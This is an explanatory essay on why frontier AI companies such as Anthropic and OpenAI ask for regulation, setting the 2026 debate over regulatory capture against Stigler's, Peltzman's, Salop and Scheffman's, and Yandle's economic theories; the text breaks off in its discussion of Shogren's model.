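# Bootleggers, Baptists and AI companies that ask to be regulated

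## Why companies ask to be regulated, and three explanations

Companies usually fight new rules on their own business, but some ask for them, and the leading AI developers have done so on and off since 2023. On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, two of them did it within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", a set of rules that giants can afford and start-ups cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI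 builders are telling us plainly*, reported both sides and ended by suggesting that maybe we should believe the companies. The dispute raises the question of why a firm would ask the state to restrict what it sells.

There are three common explanations for why AI companies ask to be regulated. Executives may sincerely think the technology is dangerous and want the law to restrain everyone, including themselves. They may want an advantage over competitors, or a mild rule in place of a harsh one. Or both motives may be present in the same company, and even in the same person. The best-known version of a related idea comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who argued in 1983 that lasting rules tend to draw support from both moralists ("Baptists") and people who profit from them ("bootleggers").

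### The companies and their critics

Most of the companies in the dispute are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. Only a few firms can buy enough computing power to train models at the largest scale.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off the current boom. Altman is its chief executive and Brockman its president.
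- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei left OpenAI to found it as a more safety-minded rival, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.
- Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis is the third laboratory head who has asked for rules.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. It releases some of its models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it has more to lose than its rivals from a rule that restricts such releases.
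- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, owns a large stake in OpenAI and trains models of its own. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation".
- Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with money in many AI start-ups. It has campaigned against state AI laws that it thinks would burden them.
- David Sacks is a technology investor who served as Trump's "AI czar". In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

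An investor in start-ups gains when rules on start-ups stay light, just as an incumbent (a firm already established in the market) may gain when they grow heavier. Any suspicion of companies that ask for regulation therefore applies equally to companies that ask for none. Regulatory capture covers both cases, because it means industry influence that turns a rule, or the absence of one, to private benefit against the public interest. Weakening capture is influence that removes, delays or dilutes a rule.

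### Sincerity, advantage, or both

The case for sincerity starts with Amodei's account of his own career. He writes that he entered the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and that by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, he was working on the risks. If so, his worry predates the business interest that is supposed to explain it. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, and claims that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". Altman called limits on AI "not a natural position for me to be excited about" in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

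Statements like these are weaker evidence than actions that set a company back, since a cynic would make them too. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", though outsiders cannot check how large it was. Employees' views are also evidence. VandeHei and Allen relay reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at both companies think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Staff who own shares would presumably lose money if the companies agreed.

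A company that sincerely fears its product could stop making it. The usual reply is that one company's restraint does little if the others carry on. Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarised OpenAI's version of the argument, which is that shared standards would keep the more cautious laboratories from falling behind. The reply is reasonable, and it explains why a frightened firm would go to Congress instead of closing a project. It also makes sincerity harder to tell apart from commercial self-interest, because a rule that removes the competitive penalty for caution is worth money to any firm that means to be cautious.

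One explanation is that companies ask for regulation to gain an advantage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, bases this argument on the difference between fixed costs and costs that grow with sales. An outside audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, so a large firm can absorb it and a start-up cannot. Legal liability for harm grows with what a product does, so it would be a burden for Anthropic. The piece argues that a company seeking an advantage would therefore ask for audits and keep quiet about liability, as Amodei did in his September essay. Economists call the first half of this argument raising rivals' costs, meaning that a firm gains from a rule that costs its competitors more. The extra income is a rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay. The liability half of the argument looks weaker since November,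 when Amodei asked Congress to keep existing liability and to hold even compliant companies responsible for careless harm, according to the Japanese report in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, attributed the September call for a slowdown to commercial strategy, because spending billions on a race for the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slowdown that everyone observes could benefit the companies even if it hurts no small rivals.

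The most damaging version of the criticism comes from people who want more regulation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted one of them, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, at length. He called Amodei's November essay "very good", but pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic had backed would have displaced some state laws and narrowed the government's power to block models. Bullock is complaining about capture that weakens regulation, which is close to the reverse of Sacks's complaint, and the two men cannot both have the whole story. A company could in principle be guilty of both charges if it sought heavy rules for small rivals and loose ones for itself, but a critic would have to show each separately.

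The mixed explanation has the most support in the companies' own words. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, noted that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its share sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. The company's record also looks mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discussed a public exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic, and Amodei each drew up a list. Amodei's included refusing to sell to companies based in China, delaying a powerful model called Mythos, and backing S.B. 53, California's law on frontier AI. Calvin's included compute deals worth $500 billion, a safety policy that dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop unilaterally, and the draft bill. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. Thezvi did not think any of them was a nefarious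 scheme, though he thought circumstances had left the company little choice in several cases.

That concession shows the weakness of the mixed explanation, which fits almost any record because a costly act can count as conscience and a profitable one as commerce. It becomes definite only when someone predicts which motive will win when the two conflict. Bullock makes such a prediction. He proposes that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill, and he expects the company to oppose it.

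### Motive, beneficiary and public effect

Much of the dispute treats three questions as one: what motivates the speaker, who gains from the rule, and whether the rule is good for the public. The answer to one does not settle the others, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a harbour town has one large ferry company and two small ones. The owner of the large company, who lost a brother at sea, asks the council to make every ferry company pay an outside inspector $40,000 a year. Her boats carry 400,000 passengers a year, so the fee adds ten cents to the cost of each ticket. Each small company carries 20,000 passengers, so the fee adds two dollars. Both small companies close, and she raises her fares. Her company gains from the rule even though she asked for it out of grief. Whether the town gains depends on how many rotten hulls the inspector finds and how much more people now pay to cross.

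Suppose instead that the large company's owner cares nothing for drowned sailors and proposes the same rule to get rid of the small companies. The inspector finds the same rotten hulls and fares rise by the same amount, so the town is no better or worse off than if the owner had cared about the sailors. If the inspector also condemns half of the large company's ageing fleet, the owner has hurt himself, but the rule may still be a good one.

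Motive, beneficiary and public effect each call for different evidence. For motive, one looks at what people said in private, what they gave up, and what they did when nobody was watching. To find out who benefits, one works out from the rule's text who it covers and what compliance costs them per unit of sales. Judging the effect on the public means estimating the harm the rule prevents and comparing it with the price rises, lost competition and delayed benefits it causes. For AI, the public effect is by far the hardest of the three to establish, because the most serious harms in dispute have not happened.

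Seen this way, the two sides on 30 November were partly answering different questions, since "They mean it" is only about motive and "Big laboratories can absorb the cost" is only about who gains. Regulatory capture, as defined above, requires both a private benefit and a loss to the public, so neither a greedy motive nor a windfall proves it alone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* is a partial exception, because it rightly separates motive from gain. It allows that Amodei "may indeed have some benevolent intentions" but still asks who benefits. A reader who accepts its answer, Anthropic and other incumbents, still needs a reason to think the safety gains would be too small to justify that benefit.

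Some critics question whether regulation would protect the public. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argued that regulators do not know how to tell from a model today what dangers it may pose later. If so, case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". This objection would apply even if every executive had good intentions.

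### The regulatory tools

What a company gains or loses depends heavily on which kind of rule it gets, and the word "regulation" covers several.

A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts, as a doctor must before treating patients. In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A power to block is milder, because the company can go ahead unless the regulator objects.

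A reporting duty requires a company to disclose certain information to the public or an agency. In AI law, this usually means reporting serious incidents and publishing a safety framework, which describes the severe harms a developer's models might cause and how it plans to prevent them. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Such a duty adds little work for firms that already write these documents, as the large laboratories do. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice.

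In an outside audit, or third-party evaluation, someone from outside the company tests a model or checks that the company follows its own framework. California added an audit requirement to S.B. 53 and then removed it, New York did much the same, and Illinois made audits mandatory. The value of an audit depends on who picks and pays the auditor. Even Sacks has called audit standards a good idea if the auditors have no ties to the companies, as 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reported from a Bloomberg interview.

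Liability makes a company pay its victims after it causes harm. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Sacks prefers product liability to any system of advance approval, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability needs no new agency, and a start-up that harms nobody has no paperwork to file. But a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, and a bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims.

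A threshold is the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. For AI models the usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or elementary calculations, performed during training. A small change in the exponent moves many companies in or out. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover models trained with a hundredth of that computing power. Whether the charge that a rule crushes small firms is true therefore depends largely on the threshold. If it is high enough, the rule binds only the companies that asked for it. American bills tend to set it high, CSIS found, while the European Union sets it lower and can also designate smaller models individually.

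Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to go further, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Amodei asked for a floor in his November essay. The White House wants a light national standard that displaces existing and future state AI laws. So a company that lobbies for "a federal framework" may be asking for more regulation than it now faces or for less, depending on the preemption clause.

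## 1971–1983: economists explain why firms want regulation

From the 1880s to the late 1950s, most American lawyers and economists explained regulation as a remedy for market failure, in which an unregulated market wastes resources or treats people unfairly. For example, a railway without competitors can overcharge the farmers along its line, and a factory can send its smoke over its neighbours. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Richard Posner (1974) called this the public interest theory and wrote that it rested on the assumptions that markets work badly when left alone and that government can correct them at almost no cost.

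If the theory were right, governments would mostly regulate monopolies and industries that impose costs on outsiders. Posner reported that about fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Agencies controlled prices or entry in airlines, trucking, taxis and stockbroking, although few economists who studied these industries saw a need for it. Even in electricity, where the case for regulation had seemed strong, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulating utilities had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), a University of Chicago publication on competition and regulation.

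The theory also could not easily explain why companies had asked for many of these rules. Railways backed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which was meant to stop them from giving discounts to selected customers, because those discounts were breaking up their cartels. American Telephone and Telegraph pressed for state regulation to end competition among telephone companies. Posner cautioned that these cases are not conclusive, since other groups supported the same laws.

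Defenders of the public interest theory replied that legislators founded the agencies for good reasons and that officials then mismanaged them. That account does not fit cases in which firms wanted the bad result from the start. Nor had anyone explained how voters' sense of the public good turns into a law. Some political scientists argued instead that an agency begins honestly and the industry gradually takes control of it. Posner asked why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not have stopped legislators from creating it.

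### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries want and politicians supply in return for votes and money. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state is useful to an industry because it can coerce people, which no private firm can lawfully do. Stigler listed four things that an industry can seek from that power.

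- Subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, even if they carried no mail. The drawback is that cash attracts newcomers who want a share of it.
- Control of entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Stigler's general hypothesis was that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.
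- Control of substitutes and complements. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- Price-fixing. Firms that have closed their industry to newcomers may still undercut each other, so they want an official body to hold prices up.

Stigler used oil to show why an industry might prefer regulation to a cash subsidy. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. He argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery, whereas the quotas went to existing firms. He dismissed the official reason, national defence, because a tariff would have protected domestic oil while the Treasury kept the money. Posner was less sure on both points, because Congress could have limited a cash grant to companies that existed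 on a certain date, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had made the defence argument look less absurd. He thought the quotas may have had mixed purposes.

Voters would presumably reject such a scheme if they all voted on it with full information, but Stigler explained why that rarely happens. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion comes to about $25 a person. Few people would study oil policy for $25 a year, and even those who did could only vote every few years, for a candidate with positions on many other subjects. The oil companies divide their gain among far fewer owners, so they have a strong reason to learn the details, hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to work for an opponent, while the public he protected may never notice.

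Small groups are also easier to organise. A company benefits from a favourable rule whether or not it helped pay for the campaign, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Stigler admitted he had no satisfactory theory of it, but he thought concentrated industries would invest more in lobbying.

Stigler recognized limits on what industries gain from regulation. Official procedure is slow and expensive, and outsiders, such as small towns that want a television channel, gain a voice in the industry's affairs. Small firms also do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. This weakens the simple view that the biggest companies write the rules.

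### The evidence on trucks and licences

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. He used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors, and included three factors. The first was the number of trucks on farms, because farmers wanted to use heavy trucks. The second was the average distance that railways carried freight, because trucks competed with trains mainly on short journeys. The third was the share of a state's roads with a good surface, because heavy trucks damage bad roads.

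All three factors were related to weight limits in the direction Stigler expected. For four-wheel trucks, each extra 100 miles in the average railway haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, and the three factors together accounted for half of the variation among 48 states. The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker. The factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and the link with road quality had a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.15, below the usual threshold of about 2. Stigler nonetheless described all three factors as statistically significant.

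Population density is another possible explanation for the pattern. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay this argument from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. In a thinly populated state, trains travel further to reach people and heavy trucks endanger fewer of them, so a legislature that cared only about safety might set the same limits. This argument less easily explains why Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

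His other test concerned occupational licences, which make it a crime to practise a trade without permission. For 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, Stigler recorded the year each state first regulated entry. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was larger and if more of its members lived in big cities, where they could organise more easily. Only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine had the expected sign, and Stigler himself called the results "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities mattered but size did not.

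Stigler also compared professions using 1960 data. Members of licensed professions earned $8,741 on average, compared with $5,768 in unlicensed ones, and they less often worked for businesses, which would have reason to oppose licensing. The income gap could be a cause of licensing, an effect of it, or the result of long training that both raises pay and gives the public a reason to want a licence. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly point out that states may have licensed trades first where customers most needed protection.

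### Peltzman's divided spoils

Stigler's theory has one winner, a compact group that taxes everyone else. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the theory into a mathematical model and reached a different conclusion. In the model, a regulator sets a price, *p*, and wants to maximise political support, *M*. Support falls as the price rises, because buyers object, and grows with the industry's profit, π, because producers are grateful. The regulator cannot choose price and profit separately, since profit depends on the price and on production costs, *c*:

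maximise *M*(*p*, π), subject to π = *f*(*p*, *c*)

The best price for the regulator satisfies the condition

*M*<sub>π</sub> × *f*<sub>*p*</sub> = −*M*<sub>*p*</sub>

Here *f*<sub>*p*</sub> is the extra profit from a price one dollar higher, and *M*<sub>π</sub> is the support that each extra dollar of profit brings. Their product is the support gained from producers. The right-hand side is the support lost among buyers, with a minus sign to make it positive. The regulator raises the price until the gain equals the loss.

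Suppose a product costs $10 to make and buyers take 30 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. The industry earns nothing at a price of $10 and its maximum profit, $100, at $20. Suppose also that each $1 increase in price loses the regulator as much support as $8 of extra industry profit gains. Raising the price from $15 to $16 adds $9 of profit, but raising it to $17 adds only $7 more, so the regulator stops at $16, where the industry earns $84. That price is higher than the $10 buyers would pay under competition and lower than the $20 a monopoly would charge.

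This happens because a small cut from the monopoly price costs the industry almost nothing, while buyers still notice it. So a regulator would allow the full monopoly price only if buyers did not react to prices at all, and would hold profit at zero only if extra profit won the regulator no support. Peltzman thought the same logic applied among buyers and among producers, so some customers may get subsidised prices and some producers may lose.

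The model does not determine how close the regulated price is to the competitive or the monopoly price, and Peltzman used it to study how regulation responds to changing conditions. It predicts that the regulator will favour producers in a depression, and will share some of the gains with consumers in an industry with growing demand and falling costs. He saw a hint of this in Stigler and Friedland's study of electricity, which estimated that regulation had no effect on prices in 1912 but reduced them by about 10 percent in 1937.

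Peltzman's test on air fares had a mixed result. Long flights cost less per mile than short ones, and he reasoned that a regulator who wanted support would spread this saving among all passengers. The gap between fares and costs would then widen with distance. A cartel would mostly stop widening the gap at around 600 miles, beyond which few travellers would consider going by land. On 29 routes in 1968, the gap widened at the same rate below and above 600 miles, as his model implied. By 1974 the pattern had vanished, because the CAB had started to base fares on costs. Peltzman admitted he could not explain the change.

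### How a costly rule can raise profits

Stigler and Peltzman mostly had in mind rules that limit entry or set prices. Safety rules and reporting duties do neither directly, and they cost money to follow, so it is less obvious why a company would want them. The antitrust economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman offered an explanation in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss until its competitor gives up, and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that can raise its competitor's costs instead need not lose money at first. It can profit even if the competitor survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less or charges more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

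Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm serves the demand that is left over after the small firms have sold their output, and when their costs rise they sell less, so more demand is left and the price goes up. The dominant firm profits if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

Δ*p* > Δ*AC*<sub>dominant</sub>

The price normally rises by only part of the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. How large a part depends on how readily buyers and small firms respond to prices and on the dominant firm's market share. With σ for that share, ε for the responsiveness of demand and ε<sub>s</sub> for that of the fringe's supply, the condition becomes

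Δ*MC*<sub>fringe</sub> / Δ*AC*<sub>dominant</sub> > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε<sub>s</sub>)

If ε is 1 and ε<sub>s</sub> is 2, the right-hand side equals 2 when the dominant firm has half the market, so the rule must raise the small firms' marginal costs by more than twice as much as the dominant firm's average cost. When the dominant firm has 90 percent of the market, the rule must raise the small firms' marginal costs by more than six times as much, because a company with almost no rivals gains little from hurting them.

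### A compliance cost with and without an exemption

Suppose a new rule costs every firm 100 a year. The incumbent sells 100 units and an entrant sells 10, so the rule adds 1 to the incumbent's cost per unit and 10 to the entrant's. Suppose also that the market price then rises by 4 and sales stay the same.

| | Incumbent (100 units) | Entrant (10 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue when the price rises by 4 | 400 | 40 |
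| Cost of the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Change in profit | +300 | −60 |
| Change in profit if the entrant is exempt and the price does not move | −100 | 0 |

The incumbent gains 300 even though it obeys the rule fully and pays as much to do so as the entrant. Any price rise between 1 and 10 would help the incumbent and hurt the entrant. Buyers pay 440 more for the same 110 units. The argument in Townhall that outside audits favour large AI laboratories relies on this arithmetic.

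The example assumes that the price rises by 4, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. A fee of 100 a year does not change the cost of making one more unit, so a firm that stays in business has no immediate reason to sell less. Morten Hviid and Matthew Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost can raise the price by driving some firms out or deterring others from entering, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman also mention. In the example, the entrant would be 60 worse off even at the higher price, so it may well close, and the loss of its output may raise the price. If the entrant was earning enough to absorb the fee, it stays, the price hardly moves, and the incumbent gains almost nothing from the 100 it paid.

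If the rule exempts any firm that sells fewer than 50 units, the entrant pays nothing and has no reason to leave or sell less, so the price stays the same and the incumbent loses 100. Even if the price rose by 0.50, the incumbent would recover only 50 of its 100, and the entrant would gain 5. An incumbent that asks for such a rule is asking for something that costs it money, at least for now.

The incumbent could still have a commercial reason to support the rule. The entrant will owe 100 as soon as it reaches 50 units, which might discourage it from growing. The incumbent may have other rivals of 60 or 70 units who have to pay. Or it may expect a rule that would cost it 500 if this one fails, so accepting a cost of 100 saves it 400. These claims all differ from the claim that the rule crushes small firms, and each needs its own evidence. The same applies to AI laws with thresholds.

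Salop and Scheffman treated the dominant firm's profit, the injury to rivals and the loss to consumers as separate conditions. A practice that raises costs and prices without increasing demand makes society poorer. If the practice also increases demand, as a standard that makes the product safer might, the gains have to be weighed against the higher price.

### Objections and replies

These theories make it easy to infer intent from benefit, but the grieving ferry owner gained from a rule that she had not sought for profit. Posner argued that researchers should show that the theory would have predicted which group would win, since otherwise every law that helps somebody at the public's expense would count as evidence for it. He knew of only three studies that had tried to do this, and he thought that only Stigler's work on trucks clearly supported the theory. He also complained that researchers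 chose industries that already looked like good examples. Later scholars turned such complaints into standards of proof for capture.

Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private gain and the public interest without establishing one.

The defenders' best reply is that Stigler's theory does not depend on anyone's motives. Economists of his day often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways it regulated. Stigler compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought the commissioners responded to the political support they received and would behave differently only if that support changed. Read this way, the theory describes general tendencies and is reasonably safe from the objection, but it is also less useful for accusing a particular executive of bad faith.

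A former federal regulator, writing in ProMarket, called Stigler's claim "a kind of fairy tale" because the regulated companies had opposed the rule in most of the cases he dealt with, though he found the claim plausible for occupational licensing. Carrigan and Coglianese mention the environmental and consumer laws that industry fought. They also mention the deregulation of airlines, trucking and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the government removed the kind of barriers that Stigler expected industries to keep. Peltzman and others later extended the theory to cover deregulation.

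Stigler had allowed for some exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and said the same theory could explain them. Carrigan and Coglianese argue in his defense that he was describing a tendency, and that his regressions tested for correlations rather than total control. Other critics writing in ProMarket disagree, saying he treated regulators as either subservient to business or untouched by it. They also fault him for treating the state as a single body, although the legislators who write a law and the officials who apply it answer to different people. His statistics support Carrigan and Coglianese's reading, though his central thesis is easy to read the way his critics do.

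The more of industry's defeats the theory allows for, the less it rules out. Posner called it "spongy" because its supporters could explain almost any outcome. If a concentrated industry wins favourable rules, they can say that a small number of firms organise easily, and if a scattered industry does, they can say that it has many votes. Its defenders have therefore settled on a narrower claim. According to one defence, published in ProMarket in 2021, two parts of Stigler's paper have lasted: his analysis of regulation as a contest among organised interests, and his point that the industry's interest weighs heavily when officials implement a rule.

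Posner also noticed that the theory did not explain why people who seek regulation almost always say that it will serve the public. If the theory is right, this talk is uninformative or misleading, but it takes effort, so it must bring some advantage. Posner suggested that it works rather like fraud in a market where buyers cannot easily judge the goods, by making it harder for voters to find out what a law will do to them. That might explain why an industry would talk about the public interest, but it does not explain the supporters who believe what they are saying and have nothing to sell.

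## 1983–1999: Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist at Clemson University in South Carolina, worked out what role those sincere supporters played after his time in government left him puzzled. In 1976 he joined the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other departments. Like many academics, he thought that regulators chose expensive methods because they did not understand economics, and he expected to teach them.

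Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that the rules looked wasteful. For example, petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. Suppose a plant has two stacks that each emit 100 tons, and that cleaning costs $10 a ton at the first and $100 a ton at the second. Halving emissions at both costs $5,500. Removing all 100 tons from the first cuts total emissions by the same amount for $1,000.

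But many of the regulators turned out to know quite a bit of economics, and companies did not always oppose the costly rules. Some companies were even afraid that Yandle and his colleagues would get rid of the rules. Yandle went back to his university unable to explain this.

By 1983, when he was executive director of the FTC, Yandle had stopped assuming that regulators try to keep society's costs down and assumed instead that they try to keep down their own. A simple rule that treats everyone alike is easy to enforce and leaves an agency fewer decisions to get wrong. The agency must also avoid angering legislators by hurting industries in their districts. Companies and workers want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully written rule can provide it while the public believes the rule exists only to benefit them. Yandle did not think this was new, noting that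 London's weavers got a provision into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to meet the London standard.

### The Sunday closing laws

Yandle took the theory's name from state laws that stop bars and liquor stores from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists, a Protestant denomination, supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, especially on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in the Garden of Good and Evil* (Shamoun and Yandle, 2016) describes bootleggers who bought liquor on Saturday and resold it at a profit on Sunday.

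The churches can argue for the law in public and be believed, which a bootlegger cannot. The bootleggers have money and a reason to spend it, and according to Shamoun and Yandle they sometimes contributed to the campaigns of local law enforcement officers and of politicians who kept the laws in force. The two groups do not have to meet or like each other. The law also suits officials, because they can easily check whether a bar is closed.

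The 1983 article gave all this only a few sentences and no evidence. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague, wrote in Boudreaux and Meiners's collection *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020) that the idea came from Yandle's youth in Georgia, where people commonly talked about such alliances. Horpedahl (2020) provided better evidence in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, which used mandatory disclosure reports to study county elections in Arkansas on whether to legalise alcohol. He found that liquor stores in neighbouring counties, where alcohol was already legal, formed coalitions with churches. Most of the money came from the stores, while the churches mainly helped in other ways. The stores were legal businesses, but they fit the theory because Yandle uses "bootlegger" for anyone who backs a rule for profit.

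### What the theory claims

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle set out the theory more fully, claiming that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. Social regulation covers matters such as health, safety and the environment, whereas economic regulation controls prices or entry in a particular industry.

Yandle explained in 1983 that a rule won through an expensive political struggle is hard to remove because the winners will defend it, so reform usually has to wait until something changes what they want. AT&T's telephone monopoly weakened when microwave and satellite technology opened up businesses that it could not enter as a regulated monopoly. In trucking, a jump in energy prices raised the cost of the roundabout routes and empty return trips that regulation had produced.

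Baptists may care most about the principle behind a rule, while bootleggers care about its details. A bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because he wants less competition but just as many drinkers.

Baptists also help enforce the law. A bootlegger loses his advantage if the bars reopen illegally, but he can't easily report them because he is breaking the law himself. Church members who watch for violations protect his income without meaning to. Politicians gain from both groups, because they can offer voters a law that expresses shared values and collect campaign support from the people who profit from it.

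One of these claims can be false while another is true. The details of a rule may favour a company that never lobbied for them, and a rule may last with the support of only one group.

### Clues in the text of a rule

If bootleggers shape the details of a rule, their influence should show in how it is written. Yandle named several signs of it, mostly from environmental law.

- Mandated technology. A specification standard tells a company which equipment to install, whereas a performance standard sets a limit on pollution and lets the company find the cheapest way to meet it. Firms that already use the required equipment, or own the patent on it, will prefer the specification.
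- Stricter limits for new plants than for old ones. These raise the cost of entering or expanding in an industry.
- Exemptions for existing firms, often called grandfather clauses. These let an incumbent avoid a cost that its future rivals must pay.
- Limits on output. If everyone produces less, the price rises for whoever can still sell.

Yandle's main example of mandated technology is the 1977 amendment of the Clean Air Act. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove sulphur from smoke, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Much of the coal in the eastern United States is high in sulphur, while western coal is cleaner. Without the requirement, a plant could have reduced its emissions by buying western coal, but a plant that had to pay for a scrubber anyway had less reason to switch. Interest groups tied to eastern coal celebrated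 the law, and so did most environmental groups. The losers were western miners, electricity customers and "(in some cases) lovers of clean air".

The scrubber requirement is hard to explain by the moral aim alone, since someone who only wanted cleaner air would not care whether a plant used a scrubber or cleaner coal. The bootleggers in this case sold coal to the companies that had to obey the rule.

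Yandle's example of an output limit is the logging restrictions that protected the spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulatory actions stopped logging on millions of acres of the owl's habitat in federal forests in the Pacific Northwest. Yandle relied on a June 1992 Wall Street Journal report, which said that the timber company Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to comply with the rules, while the limits had closed more than five million acres of federal timberland. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter, up 81 percent from a year earlier.

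These figures show that Weyerhaeuser profited from the logging limits, but not that it asked for them, and the limits came partly from courts. The most suggestive detail is that the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat outside its own timberland. Even so, the owl is a weaker example than the scrubbers, because a logging ban is the obvious way to protect a bird that lives in forests, and environmentalists would have wanted one even without Weyerhaeuser.

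Yandle also argued that both groups prefer federal statutes to common law, under which people harmed by pollution sue and a judge may shut the polluter down. He wrote that companies in a national market cannot build a cartel around unpredictable court rulings, but they can benefit from a uniform standard that makes it harder for new competitors to enter. Environmentalists find it easier to lobby Congress once than to work in fifty state capitals, and easier to sue over a technical violation than to prove damage.

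### Shogren's model: paying the Baptists

In Yandle's story, the bootleggers mostly spend their money on politicians. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, asked whether the bootleggers should also pay the Baptists. In his mathematical model, the bootleggers choose how much to give towards the Baptists' lobbying. He showed that the best amount is greater than zero unless certain conditions hold.

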